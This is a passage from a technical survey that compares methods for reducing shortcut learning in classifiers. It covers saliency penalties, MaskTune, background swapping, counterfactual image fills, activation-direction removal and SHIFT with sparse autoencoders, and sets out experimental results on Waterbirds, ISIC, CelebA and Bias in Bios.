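| Interval bounds and Ross loss | 65.2 ± 1.8 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
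| R4, sampled | – | 78.2 ± 4.5 | – | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| R4, adversarial | – | 66.7 ± 1.9 | – | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| R4, certified | – | 71.5 ± 9.2 | – | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

On Plant, the evidence for perturbation is strong. Adversarial perturbation and interval bounds beat ERM by 19 to 24 points in Heo and colleagues' experiments, with little variation between runs. The evidence that R4 improves on the best earlier combination is weaker. Certified R4 is 6 points better on Plant but less than 1 point better on ISIC, where its standard deviation is 9 points. Sampled R4 has the best result on ISIC, but its results on Plant vary too much between runs for a developer to rely on a single one. The two papers' results for the same combination of interval bounds and Ross loss also differ by 4 to 6 points, which is as large as many of the differences between methods.

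CDEP does much less well here than Rieger and colleagues reported. Heo and colleagues attribute this to differences in set-up. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch, whereas Rieger and colleagues started from a large pretrained one, and they measured worst-group accuracy instead of F1. They also used a harder version of Decoy MNIST, on which CDEP did no better than ERM. On ISIC it matched the Ross loss, but on Plant it did no better than ERM on average and its results varied enormously. In the digit experiments of Friedrich and colleagues, arbitrary masks worked almost as well for CDEP, so its earlier success may have depended a good deal on the network and training settings.

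The Ross loss can lower average accuracy. On ISIC, with each group weighted equally, Heo and colleagues found that the average fell only from 77.3% to 76.4%, but Ghitu and colleagues found a fall from 82.0% to 72.5%. On six classes from Salient ImageNet, Heo and colleagues found a fall from 96.4% to 88.3%, which adding adversarial perturbation reduced to a fall to 94.6%. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiments on ISIC, all three versions of R4 had a higher average than ERM, at 85% to 87%.

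Training also takes longer. On ISIC, the Ross loss took 2.3 times as long as ERM, interval bounds with the Ross loss 3.5 times, adversarial perturbation 4.9 times, and adversarial perturbation with the Ross loss 7 times.

The gains look less encouraging in Heo and colleagues' accuracies for each ISIC group. The last column is the average of the two groups without patches.

| Method | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Cancerous | Average without patches |
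|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.5% | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Ross loss | 99.0% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 98.9% | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 99.0% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial perturbation and Ross loss | 98.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

The ordinary network tends to predict "cancer" when there is no patch, so it wrongly flags many benign lesions. The penalties correct this, but the networks then miss more cancers: with the Ross loss, the share missed rises from 20% to 37%. Average accuracy over the two groups without patches hardly changes, and the standard deviations for single groups are often 5 points or more. Most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy therefore comes from spreading the errors more evenly. A developer might achieve something similar by raising the ordinary network's threshold for predicting "cancer".

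ISIC also lacks images of cancerous lesions with a patch beside them, the group that would matter most to a patient. Heo and colleagues came closer to testing such cases by painting over the patches in benign images with their average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after adversarial perturbation training, and from 99.6% to 82.5% after training with interval bounds and the Ross loss. Even the better network still seems to rely partly on the patch, though painting over a patch may leave traces that also affect accuracy.

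### How much the masks contribute

If smoothing matters as much as the theorem suggests, some of the benefit of a saliency penalty may come from weight decay rather than the masks. Ghitu and colleagues tested this on Decoy MNIST by separately varying the strength of weight decay and the share of training images with masks. For the Ross loss and the methods based on interval bounds, accuracy depended heavily on weight decay and hardly at all on the share of images with masks. Certified R4, by contrast, worked without weight decay and failed only when no images had masks.

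On their harder data set, which adds coloured patches to images of skin lesions, masks mattered somewhat more for most methods, but weight decay still had a large effect on the Ross loss. An experiment that reports a gain from masks should therefore include a model with the same weight decay and no masks, since tuning the weight decay could otherwise account for part of the gain.

Certified R4's sensitivity to network size partly offsets this advantage. Its accuracy fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers without retuning the settings. The sampled and adversarial versions were less sensitive.

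Mask quality also matters. Ghitu and colleagues moved, shrank and enlarged the masks to imitate annotation errors. Shrinking them had little effect on R4, and Friedrich and colleagues likewise found that the Ross loss works almost as well when masks cover only part of the patch. Enlarging them did the most damage, because the penalty then also suppressed core features. In a picture of a bird, it is therefore safer to leave a strip of background unmarked than to mark part of the bird as irrelevant.

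## Erasing, replacing and recombining parts of the input

A developer can also use saliency without putting it in the loss. Some methods erase salient regions of the training images, or move objects onto new backgrounds, and train on the edited images with an ordinary prediction loss. These edits are much larger than most of the perturbations Heo and colleagues used, so they can imitate larger shifts. But an edit can also destroy the core feature, or leave traces that the classifier uses as a new shortcut.

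### MaskTune: erasing the most salient region

The simplest of these methods comes from Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*. It needs only the ordinary labels and has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM.
2. Compute a saliency map for each training image with xGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, for the class that the network predicts.
3. Set the most salient pixels to zero.
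4. Fine-tune the network on the erased images for one epoch, with a small learning rate.

If $\mathcal A_i$ is the map for image $x_i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its values, the erased image is

$$\hat x_i = x_i\odot \mathbf 1\big[\mathcal A_i\le \mu_i+2\sigma_i\big].$$

Thresholds of $\mu_i$ and $\mu_i+\sigma_i$ erased too much of the image, and $\mu_i+3\sigma_i$ erased too little. A threshold of $\mu_i+2\sigma_i$ always leaves most of the image intact, because at most a fifth of the values in any map can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. The fine-tuning is short because more epochs or a larger learning rate made the network forget what it had learned first, and the aim is for it to use new features in addition to the old ones.

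In one test, a network had to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, a small blue square appeared in the corner of 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones. In the test images, every high digit had the square and no low digit did. MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy on these images. Erasing randomly chosen windows instead gave 59.1%, so the saliency map clearly mattered here.

One round of erasing is not enough when there are two shortcuts, because the classifier can still use the second to predict the label. With two coloured patches, accuracy on the reversed test images was 18.6% for ERM, 24.7% after one round and 97.0% after two. Repeated erasing worked only when each round kept the earlier masks. When each round started again from the original image, accuracy never rose above 31%.

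The gains on photographs are smaller but still useful. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two rows come from the Background Challenge, which pastes objects from nine broad ImageNet classes onto other backgrounds or removes the background.

| Test | ERM | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (corrected), worst group | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Waterbirds (corrected), average | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.2 | 78.0 |
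| CelebA, average | 95.6 | 91.3 |
| Background Challenge, random background | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| Background Challenge, no background | 85.6 | 88.1 |

The Waterbirds results are not comparable with those in most other papers, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first removed images whose background contained a bird and corrected mislabeled species. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 80.8% on their version, up from the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, and they attribute the rise to these corrections. Some of it probably comes from differences in training, since other researchers get 70% to 75% with ERM on the original data. The method's gain should therefore be measured from the 80.8% baseline, which makes it 5.6 points rather than 26.

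On the full ImageNet data, which had no planted shortcut, MaskTune lowered accuracy only from 78.9% to 78.2%. The method cannot erase a shortcut that is spread over the whole image, such as a slight colour change from a particular camera.

### Using the two networks to decide when to abstain

In *selective classification*, a model may decline to answer when its confidence is low. MaskTune produces two networks, one from before the erasing and one from after it, and they may rely on different features. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues multiply the two networks' probabilities for each class, and the system answers only if the largest product exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. They choose $\gamma$ on validation data so that the system answers for a set share of inputs.

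Suppose the first network relies on grass and the second on the animal. For a camel on grass, the first might give "cow" a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.10. The products are 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for "cow" and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 for "camel", so the system abstains at any threshold above 0.095. For linear models, they proved that the two versions agree on a new example exactly when the erased feature has the same relation to the other features as in training.

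On CIFAR-10, the system answered about 95% of the time and got 6.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 7.0% for the best earlier method. It tied with that method on house numbers and on cats and dogs. These test images come from the same sources as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system abstains when a shortcut stops predicting the label. Combining two networks also tends to reduce errors, which could explain some of the improvement.

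### When the erased region holds the core feature

MaskTune erases whatever the network uses most, which may be the bird. A small model shows how this can do harm. Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$, let the core feature $c$ always equal the label, and let the background $b$ equal it in 95% of training images. The model predicts the sign of

$$z=w_c\,c+w_b\,b,$$

and training uses the usual logistic loss. Suppose that ordinary training stops at $w_c=2$ and $w_b=1$. The model then classifies every image correctly. On an exception with label $+1$, for example, the score is $2-1=1$.

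The core feature has the larger weight, so MaskTune erases it, which sets $c=0$ in every training image. The weight $w_c$ no longer affects the loss and stays at 2. With only the background left as evidence, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence matches the 95% agreement, at $w_b=\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$. If fine-tuning gets that far, the score on the same exception is $2-2.94=-0.94$. Accuracy on the exceptions then falls from 100% to 0%, although scores on the majority images rise. One epoch with a small learning rate may not bring $w_b$ to 2.94, but the exceptions are misclassified at any value above 2.

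If the starting weights are $w_c=1$ and $w_b=2$, the same procedure repairs the model. It erases the background, and $w_c$ grows because the core feature predicts every label. The model classifies the exceptions correctly once $w_c$ passes 2.

Real networks can start with higher saliency on either the core or the spurious region. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) measured the average xGradCAM saliency of both regions in ERM networks. On Waterbirds, saliency was higher on the bird than on the background. Each image in Dominoes joins a photograph of a car or truck, which sets the label, to a handwritten 0 or 1 that agrees with the label 90% of the time. There, saliency was higher on the digit, which is the shortcut.

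MaskTune should therefore help on Dominoes, but in their experiments it lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 65.8%. On MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs in varied surroundings where saliency is mostly on the animal, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 66.3%. Both results are the opposite of what the small model predicts, though the standard deviation for MaskTune was 4.7 points on Dominoes and 6.3 on MetaShift. The direction of the effect is hard to predict from the saliency map alone, because average saliency doesn't show which pixels exceed the threshold in each image, and erasing part of a digit may leave enough to recognise it.

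### Decompose-and-Compose: recombining two images

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues use saliency to split each image into two parts, and test both possibilities before deciding which part is the core feature. They start from an ERM network and select the images on which its loss is lowest, most of which come from the majority groups. For each image, they hide the least salient 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels in turn. The loss changes little until the hidden part includes something the network's prediction depends on, and then rises sharply. The mask $m$ keeps the pixels that are still visible at that turning point.

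They then combine two images with different labels. If $m_i$ and $m_j$ mark the supposed core regions of $x_i$ and $x_j$, the new image is

$$\hat x=m_i\odot x_i+(1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j+(1-m_i)\odot m_j\,b.$$

The first term is the object from $x_i$, and the second is the background from $x_j$. The last term fills the remaining hole with $b$, the mean colour of the training batch. The new image keeps the label of $x_i$. For example, combining a waterbird on water with a landbird on land can produce a waterbird on land, one of the rare combinations. The method then retrains only the last layer, using both the original and combined images.

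If $m$ marks the background, the label goes with the wrong part, and the network learns to classify backgrounds from the combined images. So the method runs once with the original masks and once with inverted ones, and keeps the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose* gives the validation results for both.

| Data set | Salient part treated as core | Salient part treated as spurious |
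|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift | 79.0% | 45.0% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 83.9% |

The method fails badly on Waterbirds and Dominoes if this choice is wrong. It needs no group labels for the training images, but it needs them on the validation set to make the choice and to tune its other settings. The choice requires very little supervision because it is a single yes-or-no decision for the whole data set, though one that can't be made from the training data alone.

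With the right choice, worst-group test accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.3% on Waterbirds, from 61.3% to 78.3% on MetaShift and from 72.8% to 89.2% on Dominoes. On Waterbirds, the steps after ERM training took 19 minutes, compared with 6.5 minutes for MaskTune.

Results on CelebA also improved, from 41.7% to 81.9%, but little of that gain can come from the masks separating hair from face. Inverting the masks made almost no difference, apparently because the salient region covers only part of the hair. Moving a whole head of hair to another face also transfers a shortcut, because about 8% of people without blond hair are bald or wear a hat, compared with 0.6% of blond people, according to the counts in *Decompose-and-Compose*. The researchers also balanced the two hair colours when retraining on CelebA, which probably helped the rarer blond groups.

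### Causal Feature Alignment: matching an image without its background

In *Causal Feature Alignment*, Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues (2024) let a person decide which part of the image is the core feature. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation network, proposes several masks for an image. The method scores each mask by its overlap with the ERM network's saliency map and suggests one. A person then accepts or replaces it, because the saliency map may highlight the background. On Waterbirds, the suggestion was right 96% of the time.

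The method then blanks out everything but the bird to get a foreground-only image $x_c$. Let $\phi_{\text{ERM}}$ be the part of the ERM network that turns an image into features. Training starts from a copy, $\phi$, and minimises

$$1-\cos\big(\phi_{\text{ERM}}(x_c),\,\phi(x)\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x)),y\big),$$

where $h$ is the original last layer, which stays fixed. The first term makes the features of the full image point in the same direction as those of the bird alone. The loss constrains the features but never the saliency map, and the finished network takes ordinary images without masks.

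Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.6%, up from about 74% with ERM. Masking a fifth of the training images, roughly 960, gave most of the benefit, and masking more added little. Very few of those 960 images came from the smallest group. On the Background Challenge, accuracy with random backgrounds rose from 72.2% to 77.8%, and accuracy on the original images fell by 0.4 points.

The masks have to be fairly precise. On digits with coloured backgrounds, cropping the image roughly around the digit, or blanking the background outside a rough outline, raised accuracy only from 59% to 63%. Exact masks raised accuracy to at least 98%.

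### Background swapping and what saliency adds

In a variant of Causal Feature Alignment, a person draws a box around the bird and SAM turns the box into a mask, without any saliency map. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0%, about the same as with saliency. Saliency therefore reduces the manual drawing in this method but doesn't improve the classifier.

Roder and Schweighofer provide a fuller test of what is possible without saliency. Their rough marks on 287 images, made on a 16 × 16 grid of cells, took an annotator just over four hours. Once the network trained on these marks has found the bird in every training image, their method, automated background swapping, has four steps:

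1. Cut out the bird, using a strict threshold so that little background comes with it.
2. Remove the bird from its background, using a looser threshold so that no part of it stays behind, and fill the hole with an *inpainting* network, which generates plausible scenery.
3. Rotate, resize and move each bird, and paste it onto a randomly chosen background.
4. Train a classifier by ERM on the new images.

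Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 93.0%. When the training set contained no exceptions to the shortcut, it rose from 33.4% to 92.2%. Choosing the backgrounds requires no group labels, and drawing them at random from the whole training set lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. However, the researchers tuned settings using worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which does require group labels.

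Saliency has little room to improve the result on Waterbirds when a segmentation network can find the object and the shortcut is in the background. Segmentation also does not depend on what the classifier learned. A saliency map of an ERM network may cover the bird in one image and the lake in the next, whereas a bird detector is trained to find the bird in both. Aniraj et al. (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, warn of a similar problem: networks that learn to select image regions may select the shortcut if the only training signal is how well the regions separate the classes. Their method adds losses that favour coherent object parts.

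Saliency is more useful when no segmentation network works well, as may happen with industrial or scientific images, or when nobody can name the relevant object. It may also help when the shortcut is on the object. For example, if a bird has a tag on it, swapping the background leaves the tag in place, while MaskTune can erase it. However, in these cases it is also hardest to tell whether the salient region is spurious.

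Generated edits are another option for shortcuts that no mask can isolate. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) combines them with a teacher's feedback, much like the method Delzer and Bender tested. It reports better results than the alternatives on five data sets, without using prior knowledge of the shortcut.

### How the fill can become a shortcut

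Erasing part of an image leaves a hole, and the network can learn from whatever fills it. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, compared several fills. Their method takes a human-drawn box or mask for each image and makes two kinds of edited image. A *factual* image keeps the object and its label but replaces the background. A *counterfactual* image keeps the background, removes the object and has the label "not $y$", with the loss

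$$-\log\big(1-P(y\mid \hat x)\big).$$

The table shows accuracy on the Waterbirds test images where the bird and background don't match. This is an average over two groups, and most of these images are landbirds on water, so it is not worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training gave 76.1%.

| Fill | Object removed | Background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 81.9 ± 4.9% | – |
| Random noise | 73.2 ± 1.2% | 80.7 ± 0.2% |
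| Shuffled pixels from the same region | 71.7 ± 0.6% | 79.6 ± 0.5% |
| Tiles of the background | 81.6 ± 3.6% | – |
| Inpainting network | 85.6 ± 0.3% | – |
| Adversarial changes | – | 69.3 ± 1.5% |

Noise and shuffled pixels helped when they replaced the background but hurt when they replaced the bird. This is probably because only the counterfactual images have a noisy patch where the bird should be, so the network can learn that such a patch means "not $y$" and keep using the background in ordinary images. Shuffled pixels also keep the bird's colours. Inpainting is less conspicuous, which would explain why it did best, although flat grey is as conspicuous as noise and still did fairly well on average.

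The outline of the removed region can also reveal the object, as when a bird-shaped patch of grey replaces a bird. Chang and colleagues therefore removed a rectangle instead when they made their counterfactual images from ImageNet.

With only two classes, "not a waterbird" can only mean "landbird", so the counterfactual loss makes an empty lake evidence for a landbird. This pushes the network toward the reverse association instead of teaching it to ignore the background, which may be why inpainting lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 95.2% on images where bird and background agree.

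Combining inpainted counterfactuals with noisy backgrounds gave 89.6% on the mismatched images, and adding a saliency penalty raised this to 90.6%. The penalty alone gave 77.6%. The edits helped much less on wildlife photographs from camera sites that were not in the training data. The baseline score on these photographs, using a metric similar to AUROC, was 70.2. It rose to 72.2 with the penalty alone, to at most 71.9 with any single kind of edit, and to 74.0 with the best combination. That combination included tiling, which had been worse than no edit on the ImageNet images, so the best fill depends on the data.

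Background swapping depends much less on the fill. Roder and Schweighofer replaced the inpainting network with scrambled pixels or the image's mean colour and lost only about two points of worst-group accuracy. A constant grey or noise did somewhat worse. Here birds of both classes appear on filled backgrounds, so the fill is only weakly related to the label. Errors in the masks matter more. Marking too many cells as bird had little effect, but marking too few caused a large drop, probably because parts of waterbirds then remained in the backgrounds behind landbirds.

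Filling a region with black also makes the image unlike the training data, as the deletion test does. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) therefore fills with the median colour of the training set. Even a clean removal may not be enough at test time, since *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that image classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed.

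The fill can also matter more than the saliency map. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) weaken the regions a network depends on and keep the original label, as MaskTune does. For each training image, their method picks a competing class and searches for a small set of regions whose removal pushes the prediction towards that class. It keeps the edit only if the network's confidence in the correct class falls but its prediction stays correct. The fill blends a low-detail version of the image, a blurred version and the image's mean colour. Like MaskTune, the method needs only class labels.

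The table shows accuracy for a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen CLIP network. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the objects and ImageNet-S contains sketches.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 31.6% | 33.9% |
| Regions from Grad-CAM | 71.6% | 31.7% | 34.2% |
| Regions from the new search | 72.4% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
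| New search and blended fill | 77.1% | 49.7% | 38.0% |

On ImageNet-R, the better choice of regions added 3 points and the blended fill added another 15. The total gain is surprisingly large for a method that changes only a linear layer, but with ResNet-101 it was only 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues did not test group shift, so these results show better recognition of drawings rather than less reliance on a known shortcut. They also did not test the blended fill in randomly chosen regions, so it is unclear how much of the final gain depends on saliency.

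## Removing units and directions inside the network

Masks and background swaps work only when a shortcut occupies its own part of the image. They don't work for gender in a photograph of a face or the colour cast of a hospital's images. But the network may still have a separate *unit* for such a shortcut, meaning a neuron, channel or learned direction whose activation rises when the feature is present. A developer who finds that unit can remove it from the network without changing the images.

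### Estimating what each unit contributes

The most direct way to measure a unit's effect is to change its activation, let the rest of the network run as usual and see how the output changes. This takes one forward pass per unit, which is slow when there are tens of thousands. Let $m$ be the output of interest, such as a class score or the loss, and let $a$ be the unit's activation on some input. The first-order estimate of the effect of changing $a$ to $a'$ is

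$$\Delta m\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a'-a).$$

Deleting the unit means setting $a'=0$, so the estimate becomes $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$. This is gradient times input with the sign reversed, applied to a unit instead of a pixel. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every unit at once.

Suppose that the last layer of a bird classifier has three units, which respond to webbed feet ($a_1$), water ($a_2$) and trees ($a_3$). The classifier answers "waterbird" when the score

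$$s=2a_1+3a_2-3a_3-1$$

is positive. The gradient is (2, 3, −3) for every image, and the table shows the effect of deleting each unit.

| Image | Activations | Score | Effect of deleting feet, water, trees | Score without water and trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | −2, −3, 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, 0, 1) | −2 | −2, 0, +3 | 1 |
| Landbird on land | (0, 0, 1) | −4 | 0, 0, +3 | −1 |
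| Landbird on water | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, −3, 0 | −1 |

The estimates are exact because the score is linear in the activations. Deleting the water and tree units corrects both of the classifier's mistakes. But a developer who estimated effects using only images of waterbirds on water would find none for the tree unit, which is inactive in those images, and might delete only the water unit. The waterbird on land would still score −2. A large effect also doesn't show that a unit is a shortcut, since the feet unit has a large effect too and should stay.

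The estimate can fail in deeper layers in the same way as the input gradient, for example when a score has reached a ceiling. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that the estimate was accurate for most units in a small language model but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the activation and its replacement, as integrated gradients does.

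### Projecting out an artefact direction

A network can also represent a watermark as a pattern of activity across many neurons, which is a direction in activation space. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders and colleagues find this direction by fitting a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the watermark from those of images without it. The direction is the unit vector $v$ along which the classifier's score rises fastest.

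If $h$ is the vector of activations at the chosen layer, and $\mu$ is its average over images without the artefact, the corrected activations are

$$h'=h-v\,v^\top(h-\mu).$$

The number $v^\top(h-\mu)$ measures how far an image lies from the average clean image along $v$. P-ClArC subtracts this difference, so every image has the same value along $v$ and the next layer cannot use differences in that direction. It needs no retraining. A-ClArC instead adds the artefact's direction to the activations of clean images and fine-tunes the later layers, so that the artefact stops predicting the label.

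Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, leave the activations unchanged and penalise the model's sensitivity along the direction instead. For a class score $s$, the extra loss is

$$\lambda\big(v^\top\nabla_h s\big)^2.$$

This is the same idea as the Ross loss, with a direction in place of marked pixels, so it can cover shortcuts that no mask can isolate. It also has the same weakness, because a zero gradient at the training examples doesn't stop the output from changing when the artefact disappears altogether.

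All three variants depend on finding the right direction, and Dreyer and colleagues warn that the direction a classifier fits can differ from the one along which the artefact moves the activations. Suppose that a watermark raises the activation $h_1$ by 1 and leaves $h_2$ unchanged, but that both activations share a lot of random variation. The best classifier subtracts $h_2$ from $h_1$ to cancel that variation, giving the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Projecting this direction out of the watermark's true effect, $(1, 0)$, leaves $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is 71% as long. The projection also removes part of whatever else $h_2$ represents. The difference between the average activations for images with and without the watermark is $(1, 0)$, which is the correct direction here.

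### Rewriting one layer from a few cleaned images

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images instead of a fitted direction. Each pair contains an image with the shortcut and a cleaned version without it. The method changes the weights of one layer so that the image with the shortcut produces nearly the same activations as the cleaned version.

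A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns an incoming vector $k$ into $Wk$. Let $k^*$ be the incoming vector for the image with the shortcut, and let $z^*$ be the layer's output for the cleaned image. The edited matrix is

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top,$$

where $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the layer's usual inputs, and the method chooses the vector $\Lambda$ to bring $W'k^*$ close to $z^*$. For any other input $k$, the output changes by

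$$W'k-Wk=\Lambda\,\big(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k\big).$$

The bracket is a single number, close to zero for inputs that have little in common with $k^*$ after $C^{-1}$ downweights the patterns that most inputs share. The edit therefore affects the shortcut much more than it affects ordinary images.

The method uses attribution to choose which layer to edit. It computes integrated gradients at each layer, with the shortcut image as the baseline and the cleaned image as the input. At every layer, these scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, so their totals cannot rank the layers. The method therefore weights the scores by $C^{-1}k^*$, the direction that an edit would change, and picks the layer with the largest result. It repeats the process until the two outputs nearly agree or overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. When checked against editing every layer in turn,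 the method picked the best layer for 80% of the ResNet models tested and 50% of the EfficientNet models.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added a logo to half of the training images of one CIFAR-10 class. The table shows accuracy on test images of that class and on the whole test set.

| Method | Cleaned images | Class without logo | Class with logo | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
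| No correction | – | 94.4% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning the last convolutional layer | 20 | 89.0% | 99.6% | 93.5% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 16.9% | 17.1% | 88.3% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 76.8% | 79.3% | 92.4% |
| Rectification | 1 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Rectification | 20 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

P-ClArC closed the gap between images with and without the logo, but only because the network stopped recognising the class that contains the logo. Since the logo appears in a single class, a direction that separates logo images from the rest may largely be the direction of the class itself. Another experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They imitated an attacker who adds the logo to images of the other classes and relabels them as the target class. With the logo on many kinds of object, P-ClArC cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 6.2% and lowered overall accuracy by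 less than four points. Yang and colleagues tested P-ClArC as a rival method with only 20 cleaned images, so these results may understate what it can do.

The Waterbirds test used a ResNet-34 and ten cleaned images.

| Method | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.9% | 87.7% |
| Group DRO | 63.6% | 87.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.1% | 86.5% |
| Rectification, last layer only | 66.8% | 87.6% |
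| Rectification, layer chosen by attribution | 69.2% | 87.7% |

A gain of 6.3 points from ten images is useful, especially as overall accuracy did not fall. But the network is still far from robust, and it is less accurate on its worst group than many ordinary networks in other studies. The standard error for a group of 642 images is about 1.9 points at this accuracy, so the 2.3-point gain from choosing the layer is weak evidence that the choice of layer matters. Group DRO does much worse here than in most other studies, which suggests that the training settings did not suit it.

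Removing a shortcut doesn't necessarily make the network better at using the core feature. On the ISIC skin images, rectification reduced accuracy on benign lesions with a coloured patch from 87.5% to 62.5%, because the network no longer benefited from the patch. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch stayed at about 61%.

### SHIFT: letting a person judge the units

All of these methods start from a known artefact, whereas SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming) starts from the units that a classifier relies on. Marks and colleagues list these units for a text classifier and have a person decide which are irrelevant to the task.

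This is hard to do with neurons, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as

$$h=\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i+b+\varepsilon(h).$$

The $d_i$ are learned directions, the strengths $f_i(h)$ are mostly zero, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, in the hope that each direction will represent one recognisable thing. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many directions as $h$ has entries, but $\varepsilon(h)$ still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

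SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of deleting each learned direction on the classifier's loss, and keep those with large effects.
2. Show a person the texts that activate each of these directions most strongly and the words that become more or less likely when it is deleted.
3. Set the strength of every direction that the person judges irrelevant to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

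The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. The first step kept 67 units from across the model, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

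In the table, the "Gender" column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender. The ideal is 50%.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier using only similarity to chosen concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
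| Deleting 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Deleting 55 learned directions chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The training labels fit "man or woman" exactly as well as "professor or nurse", so they could not determine which distinction the classifier should learn. The person knew that the task was about professions and supplied that information in about 67 judgements. Labelling every biography by gender would have required reading thousands of them.

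The learned directions were essential to SHIFT. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even deleting 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%.

However, the experiment covered only one small model, two professions and one shortcut, and the researchers who judged the units knew that the shortcut was gender. Someone who didn't know this might have kept some of the 55. The experiment also shows little about how SHIFT would do with shortcuts harder to recognise than gendered words.

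### Later measurements of SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the procedure into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders, called *spurious correlation removal* (SCR). They train a linear classifier on biased data, delete a fixed number of the learned directions most associated with the shortcut, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns:

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{deleted}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

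Here $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{deleted}}$ are the classifier's accuracy on balanced data before and after the deletion, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means complete repair. The Bias in Bios result before further training would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

Automatic SCR scores are much lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports scores of 0.17 after deleting ten directions and 0.35 after deleting 500, for a widely used autoencoder with about 65,000 directions trained on the larger language model Gemma-2-2B. The original experiment had an advantage because Marks and colleagues deleted units throughout the model, whereas SCR deletes directions at only one layer. They also selected units by their effect on the classifier and then had a person choose which to delete.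 Still, the low scores suggest that a shortcut often extends well beyond the few directions most associated with it.

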